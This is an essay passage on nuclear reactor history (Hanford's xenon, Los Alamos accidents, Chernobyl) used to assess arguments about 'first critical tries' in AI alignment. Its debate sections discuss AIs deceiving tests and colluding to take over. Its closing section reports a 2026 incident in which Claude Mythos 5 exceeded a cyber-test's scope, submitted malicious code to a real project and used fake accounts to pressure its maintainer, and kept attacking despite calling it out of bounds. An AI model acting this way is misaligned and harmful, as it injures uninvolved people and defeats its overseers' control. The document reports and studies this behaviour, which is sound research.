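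A fault that comes and goes over several hours suggests a radioactive substance that builds up and decays. The physicist John Wheeler worked out from the timing that the substance was xenon-135, a gas that absorbs slow neutrons almost 4,000 times as readily as uranium-235 does.

Only a little xenon-135 comes directly from fission. Most of it comes from iodine-135, which about 6% of fissions produce. Half of any quantity of this iodine turns into xenon in 6.6 hours. The xenon then disappears in one of two ways. Half of it decays in 9.1 hours if left alone, but a nucleus that absorbs a neutron first becomes xenon-136, which is harmless. If F is the number of fissions per second, I and X are the numbers of iodine and xenon nuclei, φ is the flow of neutrons and σ measures how readily xenon absorbs them, then:

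dI/dt = 0.063F − λ₁I

dX/dt = 0.003F + λ₁I − λ₂X − σφX

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the decay rates of iodine and xenon. At a steady power both left-hand sides are zero, which gives X = 0.066F / (λ₂ + σφ). The number of neutrons that xenon absorbs per fission is σφX/F. Dividing this by the 2.5 neutrons that a fission releases gives the approximate loss in k:

loss in k = 0.026 × r / (1 + r), where r = σφ/λ₂

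The ratio r is the rate at which neutrons destroy the xenon divided by the rate at which it decays. It is proportional to the power per ton of uranium. At any power, xenon can lower k by at most about 0.026, because each xenon nucleus can absorb only one neutron before it turns into something harmless.

The table applies the formula to four reactors, using Reed's figures for power and fuel. It assumes the neutrons are evenly spread. Real losses are somewhat larger, because xenon is most plentiful near the center, where it affects the reaction most.

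| Reactor | Power | Uranium | Loss in k from xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-1, highest power | 200 W | about 42 tons | 0.00000005 |
| CP-3, a heavy-water reactor near Chicago | 300 kW | 2.8 tons | 0.001 |
| X-10, after its cooling improved | 4 MW | at least 30 tons | at most 0.0014 |
| Hanford B, full power | 250 MW | 250 tons | 0.008 |

Xenon's effect in CP-1 was thousands of times too small to notice. The effect also takes time to appear, and CP-1's first run lasted minutes. At a steady moderate power, xenon reaches about 4% of its final level after three hours, 30% after twelve and a little under two-thirds after a day.

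X-10 and CP-3 are more awkward cases, because a loss of 0.001 is measurable. An operator who was not looking for xenon could have moved a control rod slightly and attributed the change to temperature. After the trouble at Hanford, Walter Zinn's group ran CP-3 at full power long enough to look for the effect, and found it. CP-3 had been running since May 1944, so they could have run the same test months earlier.

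Physicists already knew about the isotope. *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (Shi, 2025) describes how Chien-Shiung Wu and Emilio Segrè identified two radioactive forms of xenon among the products of uranium fission at Berkeley and published papers on them in 1940. They withheld some of their data for secrecy, including, according to Shi, what the reactor physicists later needed to know about how xenon absorbs neutrons. If so, the information existed before anyone designed the B reactor, but it had not reached the people who could have used it.

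Extra fuel solved the problem. The physicists' design had called for about 1,500 fuel channels in a roughly circular pattern. DuPont's engineers, who liked a generous margin, had also put channels in the corners of the graphite block, for a total of 2,004. Filling these extra channels made the active part of the reactor larger, which reduced leakage and raised k enough to offset the xenon. The B reactor reached full power in February 1945, and the next two Hanford reactors started with full loads.

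The engineers had not foreseen xenon specifically, but they had left room for something to go wrong, and xenon happened to lower k. An unknown effect that raised k with power would have been much harder to survive, and spare channels would not have helped. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on If Anyone Builds It, a companion website to a book on AI risk, raises this possibility for CP-1. If some unknown effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the neutron level rose, nobody could have put the cadmium back in time.

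### Los Alamos: accidents among experts

Los Alamos had four criticality accidents in fifteen months, and Hutchinson and colleagues reconstruct them all. In the first, in February 1945, a burst in the Dragon experiment was larger than planned and made the uranium hydride blister and swell.

In June, experimenters put 35.4 kilograms of enriched uranium in a plastic box inside a tank and began to fill the tank with water. Water slows neutrons and reflects them back. Water leaked into the box, and the uranium went supercritical before the tank was full. The water inside the box boiled and the level in the tank fell, which ended the reaction. Some people received nonlethal radiation doses, and the laboratory experimented with the uranium again three days later. At the time nobody classed either event as a criticality accident.

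The two fatal accidents, Daghlian's and Slotin's, involved the same 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium. On 21 August 1945, Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks, which reflect neutrons, around it. He had just seen from the counters that one more brick would make the assembly supercritical, and he was moving the brick away when he dropped it onto the assembly. He knocked it off at once, but by then about 10^16 nuclei had split. That many fissions release only enough heat to bring a liter of water to a boil. Daghlian received a dose of about 510 rem and died within a month.

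Nine months later Slotin was showing colleagues how to bring the same plutonium close to criticality. His screwdriver slipped, and the upper half of a beryllium shell dropped into place around the plutonium. He pulled the shell off before most people could have reacted, but received more than 1,000 rem and died nine days later.

Both men knew the relevant physics, including how small their margin for error was. Only about 0.2% of the neutrons from plutonium fission are delayed, a third of the share for uranium-235, so prompt critical is much closer to critical in plutonium. Past prompt critical, a reaction in solid plutonium is over before anyone can move. The physicists could not calculate criticality accurately for such irregular assemblies, but this made no difference in Daghlian's case because he had measured it correctly a moment before.

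Hutchinson and colleagues warn against blaming the accidents on carelessness, and stress the pressure of a war in which thousands of soldiers were dying every day. That is a fair defense of the first two accidents. But Japan had announced its surrender before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's happened during a peacetime demonstration.

After Slotin's death, the laboratory required experimenters to work by remote control unless an assembly could become critical only through several independent and improbable failures. They had to monitor the neutrons and limit the speed of assembly to leave time for a person to respond. They also had to predict the critical point from subcritical measurements, provide two independent safety devices and follow written procedures. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, only one accident in a US criticality experiment has killed anyone since then.

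Fermi's team had followed several of these rules in 1942, but Slotin could stop the reaction only with his own hands. His group had grown used to the danger through earlier successful experiments, and it kept working by hand even after a death in the group.

### Castle Bravo: the lithium that was not inert

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, on 1 March 1954. Its fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, but they assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. However, a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb yielded about 15 megatons instead of the forecast 5 or 6; If Anyone Builds It rounds this to three times the expected yield. The first full-scale hydrogen device, tested in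 1952, could not have revealed the mistake because it did not use lithium fuel. The site's remoteness limited the harm, but fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. This was a failure of nuclear data for fusion fuel, not of criticality theory, but like Bothe's error, it came from a wrong belief about one material.

### Chernobyl: when more power raises k

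The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 used graphite to slow its neutrons, as CP-1 did. It was otherwise very different, and was designed to produce 3,200 megawatts of heat. Ordinary water flowed past the fuel to carry the heat away, and some of it boiled. Because the graphite did most of the moderating, the water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. When more of the water turned to steam, fewer neutrons were absorbed and k rose. Reactor engineers call this a positive void coefficient. Higher power makes more steam, which raises the power further. In most Western power reactors the water is also the moderator, so boiling lowers k.

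The standard account of the Chernobyl accident is *INSAG-7*, which the IAEA's safety advisory group published in 1992 to revise its 1986 report. The earlier report had relied on Soviet information and mostly blamed the operators. With the fuel in the reactor at the time, turning all the water to steam would have raised k by four or five times the delayed-neutron fraction, far more than enough to make the reactor prompt critical.

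Tests at the start of the reactor's life were reassuring, but the coefficient changed with age. A new reactor of this type had fresh fuel and extra absorbers in its core, and extra steam had little effect on k or even lowered it. Over the next two years or so, the fuel burned up, the operators removed the absorbers, and the coefficient became strongly positive.

The control rods had a flaw as well. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod and kept water out of the channel when the operators withdrew the rod. When the rod was all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with more than a meter of water beneath it. As the rod started back in, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so k rose in the lower part of the core before the absorber could lower it. The rods took at least 18 seconds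 to go all the way in.

On the night of the accident, the operators were preparing to test whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts or more, but the power dropped to about 30. Xenon was building up, as it does after a reactor's power falls, because iodine keeps decaying into xenon while fewer neutrons are available to destroy it. To raise the power again, the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods, but they reached only 200 megawatts. The reactor was least stable at such low power.

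They began the test at 1:23 a.m. The pumps slowed, and more of the water began to boil. About 36 seconds into the test, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods began moving together into the core from the top. Within seconds the power surged far beyond what the reactor could withstand. *INSAG-7* concludes that the attempt to shut the reactor down may well have been the decisive factor in destroying it.

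Some of the people responsible for the design had known about these problems. In 1975 an accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had shown how hard the design could be to control. In 1983 physicists measured the rod effect during start-up tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at the Chernobyl reactor itself. The chief designers told the other plants that they would restrict how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but they never did. The operators broke a rule requiring a minimum number of rods in the core, but nobody had explained to them that the shutdown system depended on that minimum.

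The chain reaction stopped only when the explosion tore the core apart. The building was not strong enough to contain the release, and graphite burned for days. Two workers died that night, and radiation sickness killed 28 more people over the following months. Engineers later changed the rods, the fuel and the absorbers in the remaining reactors of this type, which reduced the void effect to below the delayed-neutron fraction. The physics behind these changes was known well before 1986.

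### A chain reaction without the heat

Xenon and steam had no noticeable effect at CP-1 because it ran at such low power. Engineers now call such a start zero-power or cold criticality. World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) defines it as a self-sustaining chain reaction below full operating temperatures, with no fluid actively removing heat. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Valar's Ward 250 achieves criticality*, the test lets engineers check their assumptions about the fuel, the moderator and the control system before raising the power. It cannot show them how the reactor behaves when hot, or after fission products have built up for days.

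The distinction has come up repeatedly in a US government program to speed up testing of new reactors, which aimed to have at least three critical by 4 July 2026. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first, on 4 June, and Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed two weeks later, both at zero power. Patel (2026), in *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, reports that a fourth reactor was critical by the deadline. A fifth became critical in August.

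Valar, a company founded in 2023, approached the problem in stages. In November 2025 it took part in a zero-power experiment at a national laboratory's test center in Nevada. WIRED's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Valar Atomics Says It's the First Nuclear Startup To Achieve Criticality*, noted that the experiment combined Valar's fuel and technology with structural parts from Los Alamos and was not the company's own reactor. POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* describes a week-long campaign of 26 subcritical tests and 10 critical arrangements, which gave Valar data for checking its computer models. Valar had separately tested heat and pressure in a full-scale prototype with no nuclear fuel. Ward 250 then combined the nuclear and thermal systems.

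POWER Magazine quotes Valar as saying that "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering." The B reactor is a counterexample to the first half. It was critical and its pumps and controls worked, but a nuclear reaction that became important only at high power stopped it. Reactor designers now have decades of data on xenon, so Valar is unlikely to repeat that surprise. But designers who use a new combination of fuel, coolant and geometry still have to show that k changes with temperature and time as they calculated.

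Ward 250 moved quickly from one stage to the next. By 1 July it was generating electricity, according to Deseret News (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Startup activates nuclear microreactor live on stage* reports that the company ran it at 37% of full power at a public event to supply a desktop computer. Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026) puts its electrical output at around 10 kilowatts; it is a research reactor, much smaller than the five-megawatt model Valar wants to sell. As of September 2026, it had not run long enough to show that it was reliable over years.

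## What do writers on AI conclude from the pile, and does the history support them?

Yudkowsky was already using CP-1 in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI might advance. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives the pile as an example of a steady process with an abrupt result. The crew added material one layer at a time, but the number of neutrons levels off when k is 0.9994 and keeps growing when k is 1.0006. Yudkowsky wrote that Chicago's students would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

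The AI equivalent was a system that improves itself, and he asked what its multiplication factor would be. He called the analogy inexact. In uranium the same event happens repeatedly, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so progress in AI would not follow a smooth curve at a calculable rate.

In that essay the pile mainly illustrated how sudden a threshold can be. Yudkowsky's later writing puts more emphasis on the fact that Fermi predicted the threshold.

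### The argument from understanding

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that the central difficulty of alignment is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could. To judge how hard the problem is, they look at space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, three fields in which engineers often fail.

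They draw four "curses" from reactors, mainly from Chernobyl: the underlying process runs faster than people can react, it can amplify itself, the margin between a useless machine and an explosive one is narrow, and complications can put the machine into a state nobody designed. They think AI has all four, in a worse form. Transistors switch even faster than neutrons multiply, and an overheating reactor does not redesign itself or try to fool its operators.

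CP-1 is their example of the narrow margin. They write k as a percentage and say Fermi's team could calculate that 100.06% was safe and 100.9% lethal. They ask readers to imagine people stacking the same bricks with little idea of where the heat came from. The bricks would be barely warm at 50% and noticeably warm at 99.9%. If the next step took the pile to 102.4%, there might be an exclusion zone around Chicago.

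The If Anyone Builds It companion website lists what CP-1 lacked, including inspectors, a rulebook, an oversight committee and a containment building. Young men waiting for the draft stacked the bricks. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, is said to have turned white when he found out. The website argues that the pile did no harm because Fermi knew the rules governing it: "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater." If nobody had understood the pile, inspectors and certified bricklayers would not have helped much.

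They make the same point in a dialogue between Salviati and Simplicio, two characters from Galileo. Simplicio wants to keep stacking bricks because scientists cannot agree on where the danger begins. Salviati answers that the disagreement is a reason to stop and work out the science first. The authors think AI developers are in Simplicio's position, and that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction. In the book, they compare the task to alchemists in the year 1100 building a nuclear reactor that has to work in space on the first try.

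They acknowledge that Fermi could have been wrong, and that he avoided many of the complications of useful reactors by running at low power. They decline to judge whether he was right to go ahead, because that depends on the wartime stakes and the team's other options.

### Did Fermi hold back, or was the limit built in?

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Fermi raised k to 1.0006 and didn't order the rod out any further because he knew what would happen if he did. But Fermi gives 1.0006 as the value with all the cadmium removed, so pulling the rod out further could not have raised k much.

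The important restraint came earlier, when the crew stopped at layer 57 of a design that called for about 75. The history supports the claim that Fermi chose to stay just above critical, but he did it by limiting the size of the pile. This was much safer than relying on an operator, who has to show restraint every time and can make mistakes. The pile could not reach prompt critical no matter which rods anyone pulled. The closest equivalent in AI would be a limit on what a system can do, rather than a promise to use it carefully.

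The margin was also wider in practice than it looks as a percentage. Critical and prompt critical are only 0.65% apart in k, but crossing that gap in CP-1 would have taken at least five more layers of graphite and uranium, or more than a day's work. A narrow margin is less dangerous the more finely people can control their approach to it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also says that at 100.9% the neutrons would multiply every few microseconds and the reactor would detonate, but an overshoot in Chicago would have been slower. In CP-1's graphite, a neutron lived for about 1.5 milliseconds. At a k of 1.009, the formula for delayed neutrons gives a period of about half a second. The automatic safety rod took about two seconds to go in, and in that time the power would have grown about 40-fold. The rod operated at half a watt on 2 December, so from that level the power would have reached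 about 20 watts, a tenth of the power at which the team deliberately ran the reactor ten days later.

This assumes that the safety rods could absorb enough neutrons to offset 15 times the actual excess. Whether 100.9% was lethal therefore depended on the safeguards as well as on k.

The paper's example of a detonation is SL-1, a small US military reactor that exploded in Idaho in 1961. In the usual reconstruction, a control rod stuck and someone pulled it out 20 inches instead of 4, which raised k to 1.024. The power doubled every 2.5 milliseconds and reached 20 gigawatts. The explosion killed all three operators. These figures imply that a neutron in SL-1 lived for about 0.06 milliseconds, a twenty-fifth as long as in CP-1. Fermi's graphite made his pile much more forgiving than the reactor the paper compares it with.

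### Were precautions absent?

CP-1 had no containment or outside oversight, but it had many precautions. Reed writes that Fermi planned for "deliberate over-control". According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, three men with cadmium solution backed up the rods because nobody had done anything like this before and the team did not want to depend entirely on mechanical rods.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the precautions depended on understanding, and that none of this was for show. That is largely true, since the team could trust the safety rods only because they knew about delayed neutrons.

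Some of the precautions, though, such as the nightly readings and the padlocks on the cadmium strips, were the kind that belong in a rulebook. Fermi applied such rules even to Anderson, who understood the pile as well as almost anyone.

The deaths at Los Alamos are stronger evidence that understanding is not enough. Daghlian and Slotin knew the physics, and fatal accidents in criticality experiments nearly stopped only after the laboratory adopted strict rules. Yudkowsky's own example of Mars Observer supports the same conclusion.

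The history therefore supports the claim that rules are of little use to people who don't understand what they are dealing with, but not the idea that understanding makes rules unnecessary.

### Was the prediction theoretical or measured?

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi "calculates" that the pile will become critical between layers 56 and 57. But he got this figure by extrapolating from readings on the nearly finished pile, not by deriving it from first principles.

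Forecasting from the test piles alone was harder. Smyth points out that it depended on working out infinite-lattice k correctly from each test pile, averaging the different lattices correctly, and allowing correctly for leakage. CP-1 became critical at three-quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates, so builders who relied on those estimates and took no readings would have overshot.

The team knew from the theory of delayed neutrons that growth would be slow just past the threshold and extremely fast a little further on. Neutron counts from a subcritical pile can show that a threshold is coming, but not how fast growth will be beyond it. The team's knowledge of delayed neutrons is therefore the best support in the history for the argument from understanding.

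Even so, the counts would have alarmed an attentive builder who had no theory. The reading on the central foil nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54. Salviati reasons similarly in the dialogue when he takes the bricks' jumps in power as a sign of a self-reinforcing process.

Fermi's own record also shows how much the measurements mattered. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares criticize him for answering "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the possibility of a chain reaction in 1939, and conclude that he was simply wrong. Fermi was no less able a physicist in 1939 than in 1942, but by 1942, when his judgment proved right, he had seen dozens of experiments.

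None of this refutes Yudkowsky's claim that experiments on weaker systems may not teach developers enough, and that developers won't get another chance if those experiments fall short. In *Irretrievability*, he denies ever having said that people must get alignment right from pure theory with no experience, and says that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle. He blames the misunderstanding on mathematical papers that MIRI published around 2015.

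### Do engineers succeed by choosing easy problems?

*Irretrievability* gives a different explanation for why careful engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. They know which problems they understand well enough to attempt, and they refuse the rest. Yudkowsky imagines asking a nuclear engineer for a reactor in which plain water is the only neutron absorber. The engineer would refuse, partly because nobody can add or remove water as quickly as a control rod, and partly because water boils when the reactor overheats. He then imagines asking an aerospace engineer to build a contagious virus that stops aging, using the methods that work for space probes. Those methods start from a design that should work for well-understood reasons, and no such design exists for the virus. He thinks none exists for superintelligence either.

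This describes CP-1 well in November 1942, when the team had measured a k above 1 for each of its main lattices, but not the project a year earlier, when nobody could be sure of getting k that high. If Fermi's group had attempted only what they already understood, they might never have started.

Fermi's team could safely start with a poor understanding of the problem, because a pile whose k is too low to sustain a chain reaction does no harm. By the time the work became dangerous, they understood the problem well. Yudkowsky would say that AI developers can do this only up to a point, because the systems they can safely study differ from the dangerous ones.

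### Was CP-1 a critical try at all?

If k had been too low in CP-1, the team could have improved the pile or started again. The only dangerous failure was an overshoot, which might have killed many of the country's leading reactor physicists, who were standing in the squash court, and contaminated part of Chicago. Even then, physicists elsewhere could have tried again. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the experiment could not have destroyed humanity.

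A mistake at CP-1 would also have been easy to undo, because people stood next to the machine and could stop it with several independent systems. It would have become irreversible only if the power had risen faster than those systems could act. Yudkowsky contrasts ordinary machines with the Viking 1 lander, which NASA could reach only by radio once it was on Mars. NASA had built the lander to accept new software from Earth, but in November 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. Engineers never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

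The atomic bomb program faced one question that fits the definition of a first critical try much better. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was practically impossible, and the physicists went ahead with the first bomb test in July 1945.

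Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946. They compared the energy fusion would produce with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Even on assumptions that favored ignition, the losses were larger at every temperature. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The ratio of energy gained to energy lost corresponds to k in a pile, since the reaction spreads only if the ratio is above 1. But the physicists could not approach ignition in steps, the way Fermi had approached criticality, so they had no equivalent of the nightly readings that made up for the test piles' error at CP-1. They therefore needed a safety margin large enough to cover every mistake they might have made, including leaving out a reaction.

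Castle Bravo's designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, which shows that such an omission was possible. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, and their calculation is a better example than CP-1 of humanity facing total stakes on the first attempt. It is also less comforting, because its success depended entirely on the argument being correct.

### Objections to the comparison

Readers began objecting to Yudkowsky's use of the pile as soon as he published *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. One commenter, Tyrrell, pointed out that Fermi had used a powerful model to make a precise prediction. Tyrrell thought Hanson was more like Fermi in the debate over AI, because Hanson had a model and drew a definite conclusion from it, while Yudkowsky was more like someone warning Fermi that an unforeseen event at layer 32 might upset his calculations.

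Another reader replied that Hanson had only fitted a rough trend to a few historical events, whereas Fermi had described a mechanism and confirmed it by experiment. But the reader added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either, so the story of the pile showed only that a sudden takeoff in AI was plausible.

That is a fair criticism of the 2008 argument, which used the pile to suggest how AI might behave, but it has less force against the 2025 version. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody has the kind of knowledge about AI that Fermi had about the pile, and they use the pile as a standard that developers fail to meet. This argument does not require AI to resemble uranium. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky similarly says that his imaginary water-controlled reactor only shows how a competent engineer thinks, and that its details do not correspond point by point to anything in superintelligence.

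Using the pile as a standard, however, cannot show how difficult alignment is. Commenters on the 2026 post made a similar complaint about its historical examples. They thought the examples showed that a problem can be very hard despite favorable conditions, but not that alignment is very hard. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, agreed that there will be critical tries. He expects work with weaker AI systems to lower the chance of catastrophe substantially, and thinks Yudkowsky has not engaged with the most plausible reasons for believing this. He thinks they disagree about how much that work helps, and that the post gave him no reason to change his estimate. CP-1 eventually let Fermi's team measure the equivalent for their small piles, which had given k to within about 0.004. Nobody has a comparable figure for how well lessons from one AI system carry over to a more capable one.

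## Can tests on weaker AI systems do what the smaller piles did?

Fermi's team used a pile with about 7% of the critical volume to work out how much material a full-size reactor would need. Tests on weaker AI systems could serve the same purpose if they shared the features that made the small piles informative.

### What made the small piles informative

The small and large piles contained the same lumps of uranium in the same graphite, and neutrons obey the same laws in both. When k passes 1, a neutron still scatters off carbon nuclei, and a uranium-235 nucleus is no more likely to absorb it than before. Only the total number of neutrons changes, because the chain reaction no longer dies out. Measurements of the lattice made below this threshold therefore remain valid above it.

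The approach was also smooth, so Fermi's readings gave him a signal below the threshold that became clearer as he got closer.

Neutrons also behave the same way whether or not anyone is counting them. An indium foil absorbs a few and slightly lowers the neutron density around it, but physicists can calculate that effect and correct for it.

Even so, low-power reactors gave no useful warning of the xenon at Hanford, because xenon's effect at low power was too small to notice unless someone looked for it. A safe test therefore needs the same materials and laws, and conditions in which every important effect is large enough to measure.

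### The case for learning from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He argues that they can still learn from experiments and failures before then, and thinks Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on that try with being unable to learn beforehand. Researchers can already study alignment failures on a small scale, and they have standards for understanding the inside of a neural network that they cannot yet meet. Christiano expects ordinary trial and error to teach them a lot.

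He also doubts that conditions will jump suddenly from safe to dangerous. Developers can keep training an AI as its abilities grow and correct it at each stage, much as Fermi took readings every few layers. They do not have to train it at a low level of intelligence and hope that its good behavior survives a leap to a much higher one. Christiano compares this to animal breeding. If people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks the results would probably hold across the present range of human ability. With careful breeders, the process might break down only far beyond that range.

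Deception is a harder case because a deceptive AI would make the tests themselves unreliable. Yudkowsky argues in his 2022 list that some problems will stay hidden until an AI is dangerous, since an AI might change its outward behavior to look more aligned. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. In his view, they will fail if they never solve it, whatever else they have learned, but solving it would let them go on to study the remaining problems.

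Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, wrote in a comment on Christiano's post that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. Developers could then catch clumsy attempts and learn from them. Marks also suggested that studying how results change as models become more capable could give researchers some confidence that an alignment method will keep working.

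Carlsmith agrees in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that developers might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from that. He also thinks people should try to prevent the simplest kind of critical moment, in which a single AI could take over by itself. That moment may never come if power stays widely spread and defenses keep improving. But people may need superintelligent AIs to keep each other in check, and those AIs might be able to take over if they cooperated. Tests on one model at a time would reveal little about that danger. Carlsmith also warns that developers may not know when a critical try is happening, whereas Fermi could see his coming on a graph.

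*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from Claude's developer Anthropic, proposes a strategy for early AGI that relies on catching failures. The essay compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, in which bumpers along the gutters keep a badly aimed ball on course. Developers would give top priority to building and testing safeguards that let them correct a misaligned model, even if they had no general solution to alignment.

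Christiano does not expect companies to do such work automatically. They can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically. CP-1's builders, by contrast, had to improve their lattice before they could go on, because a k of 0.87 was too low to sustain a reaction. Marks was more hopeful about commercial pressure, since nobody could use an AI to run a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things.

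### Ten dollars and a billion dollars

Yudkowsky replies in *Irretrievability* (2026) that a test's safety makes it different from the dangerous case. Developers can only experiment on AIs that cannot kill everyone, and an AI that reasons correctly will know it cannot. Its behavior is then poor evidence of how it would behave if it could. Similarly, watching someone handle ten dollars does not show whether they are fit to handle a billion, because an intelligent thief would wait for the billion. This holds even if the person has become no cleverer in the meantime.

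He also imagines philosophers in a Greek city watching a boy to see whether he would make a trustworthy dictator. The boy knows they are watching, and bigger people hit him when he misbehaves. Neither will be true once he rules the city.

These examples show why good behavior in a test is weak evidence. Bad behavior is still informative, because someone who steals the ten dollars has shown that they should not be trusted with the billion. In a pile, low and high readings were equally trustworthy, so the team learned as much from a k of 0.87 as from a k of 1.07. If Yudkowsky is right, tests on weaker AIs can show that a model is unsafe but not that a more powerful one will be safe.

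Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave an engineering version of the argument in a comment on the post. Engineers can test a space capsule with a dummy of about the same mass as an astronaut, because the capsule works the same way with either. He asked readers to imagine that the capsule's software had a variable recording whether live astronauts were aboard, that many other calculations depended on it, and that nobody could read the code. A successful flight with a dummy would then be little evidence of how a flight with a crew would go.

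He added that an AI might behave differently even without planning to deceive. An AI running a whole research program would encounter ideas and arguments it had never seen in testing, and they might change its goals. He compared this to the difference between running a car for a day in a workshop and driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow. Chernobyl's reactor had a similar problem. Steam had little effect on k when the fuel was new but raised it dangerously two years later.

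Experience can also mislead. Yudkowsky's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay a German attack for at least three days, long enough to bring up troops, and disregarded war games that suggested otherwise. In May 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes, and France fell. One commenter, citing military historians, objected that the line had served its purpose of forcing a single decisive battle, mostly in Belgium, which the French army then lost. On either account, the lessons that French planners drew from the First World War failed them in the Second.

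### How much carries over?

Several readers thought that Yudkowsky and his critics agreed on more than they realized. One commenter pointed out that the critics accepted the idea of a first critical try, so the real disagreement had to be about how much learning carries over to it. Yudkowsky's post offered no argument that could settle this. A commenter defending him agreed that the question was how much, and argued that showing that some learning carries over doesn't answer it. If Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, it doesn't help to tell her that selling paintings brings in money.

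Marks, by then an established safety researcher, said that how much developers can learn from weaker systems depends on how much time they have with them, how well they use it, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Another commenter argued that the burden of proof is on Yudkowsky, because forecasters can usually learn something from similar cases, and anyone who expects one future step to differ from all the earlier ones should explain why. The commenter also asked whether safety researchers at AI companies find that they can learn a great deal about each model from the one before it.

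Gradual steps do not always help, however. One reader illustrated this with the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size might do so, testing one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large does not make the full-size test safer. The smaller bombs do not ignite the atmosphere, and nobody learns how close they came. People who think gradual progress will make AI safer therefore need to explain how the earlier steps reduce the risk of the later ones.

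Kokotajlo treats being a "first try" as a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try, while sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already returned safely is barely one. He puts superintelligence fairly close to the first example, at least under present conditions.

He also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If two independent tries each had a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of both succeeding would be about 44%. He thinks competition between companies and a poor understanding of how AI works make the odds much worse. His tentative judgment is that the chance of failure is 80 or 90% if companies race ahead as planned.

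According to Kokotajlo, people could make a future attempt less of a first try by running large, realistic tests beforehand, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring so that one failure would not be catastrophic. One commenter put much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, because it could reveal a problem before it was too late. Another replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. A warning helps only if people act on it, so Christiano's concession about institutions applies here too.

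### What happens when a model recognizes a test?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an unplanned chance to study these questions while testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI (2026) reports that some of the models took unauthorized actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

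Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the code. They then condensed the model's work so far into a summary, as AI agents commonly do on long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The model continued for up to 50 turns while another program supplied realistic responses to its actions. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

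With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's answers therefore did not predict its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to find out. If so, the model's alignment failed to carry over from one situation to another even though the model had not become more capable.

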